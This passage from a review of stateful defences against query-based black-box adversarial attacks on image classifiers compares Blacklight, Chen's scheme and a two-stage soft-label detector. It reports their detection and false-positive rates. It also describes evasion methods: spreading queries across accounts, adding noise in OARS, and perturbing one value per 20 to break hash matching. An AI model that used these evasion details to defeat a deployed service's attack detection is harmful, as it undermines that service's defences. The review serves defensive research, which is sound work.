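NES needs about 900 queries against an undefended CIFAR-10 model, and Blacklight less than doubled that number. Feng and colleagues estimated the extra expense at under $1 in that case and about $18 for HSJA on ImageNet. They also beat Chen's scheme on CIFAR-10 at least 98% of the time by running ordinary attacks across 2 to 21 accounts. Chen and colleagues had estimated that attackers would need far more accounts, mainly because they had not expected the attacks to succeed with only 67 to 1,063 queries.

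Making Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 increased false positives from 0.2% to 0.9%, yet every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time. The service could reveal less by returning random labels instead of rejections, but then an attacker may get a wrong label just by sending the same clean image twice. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023) formalised the trade-off between detection and false positives by deriving upper bounds on detection rates.

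### A defence against OARS

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, June 2026) proposed a detector with two stages. The first works like Blacklight but rounds pixel values more coarsely, in steps of 80, and adds secret randomness to the rounding. This catches noisier copies of an image but also flags more harmless queries, such as successive frames from a security camera. The second stage therefore checks whether the model's probability for the first query's label follows a trend over at least 15 similar queries. An attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers, so the probabilities tend to drift, while those for camera frames should not.

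The test traffic mixed attack queries with ordinary images and camera frames. Across five attacks, the new detector caught every attack query, with average false positive rates of 0% on CIFAR-10 and 6% on ImageNet. Blacklight caught an average of 97% of attack queries on CIFAR-10 and 91% on ImageNet, with false positive rates of 31% and 42%. The camera frames caused most of Blacklight's false positives, so its published rate of under 0.1% doesn't hold for services that receive video.

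Lee and colleagues tested the first stage against OARS by running modified versions of HSJA and the Boundary attack on 20 images from each dataset. Neither attack succeeded within 50,000 queries. For HSJA, the noise needed to avoid rejection rose from ±6.5 to ±13.7 on CIFAR-10 and from ±8.1 to ±17.9 on ImageNet, apparently measured on the 0-to-255 scale. In their discussion, however, they describe OARS as succeeding, but only with so much noise that the attack loses its purpose. They may define success differently in the experiments and the discussion.

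A stronger reason to doubt the result is that Lee's implementation of OARS may have been weak. In the same test, it also failed every time against Blacklight on CIFAR-10, where Feng and colleagues had measured success rates of 82% and 98% for the same two attacks. Lee's attacks took 20,000 to 35,000 queries even without any defence, while Feng's versions beat Blacklight on CIFAR-10 with 1,615 and 3,302. The researchers also didn't test an attacker who tries to hide the trend in the probabilities, for instance by sending queries in a shuffled order.

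Lee and colleagues also found a simpler way to evade Blacklight. They changed one randomly chosen value in every run of 20 by a full rounding step, so that few hashes matched those of earlier queries. With this change, the Boundary attack evaded Blacklight and still produced an adversarial image with little distortion.

### The limits of secrecy

A record of queries cannot reveal an attack that an adversary prepares on their own computer. Even the queries used to train a substitute model can be photographs of different things, which look like normal use. Chen and colleagues therefore recommended combining stateful detection with a classifier trained on attacks against other models. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the success rate of transferred FGSM images from 73.8% to 14.4%, about the same as the classifier's error rate on clean images, which had risen from 7.8% to 14.6%. The protection again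 comes from a more robust classifier.

An attacker can also combine the two approaches, using a substitute model to reduce the number of queries. Chen and colleagues' version succeeded only 14% of the time, but better substitutes could make such attacks hard to notice. When Li and colleagues simulated an attacker who learns the exact gradient from each query, a PGD attack needed only about three queries, and Blacklight missed 19% of these attacks.

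The model may also not stay secret, because someone may leak its parameters or an attacker may copy it by training on its answers. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their defence stops working if an attacker learns the model's weights, because the attacker can then do the whole search offline. Their scheme also offers no protection against an attacker who will accept any mistake. If the classifier is 92% accurate, that attacker needs to try only about 13 ordinary images to find one that it misclassifies.

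The evidence on deployed systems is mostly indirect. Mahmood, Chen, Li, Feng and Lee, each with colleagues, tested models they controlled and used commercial services only to estimate prices and query limits, if at all. Hidden parameters did not protect the content-moderation service that Sehwag and colleagues fooled, or the commercial vision-language models mentioned in the paper on SAEgis. But neither result shows whether the service checked for adversarial inputs or compared successive queries.
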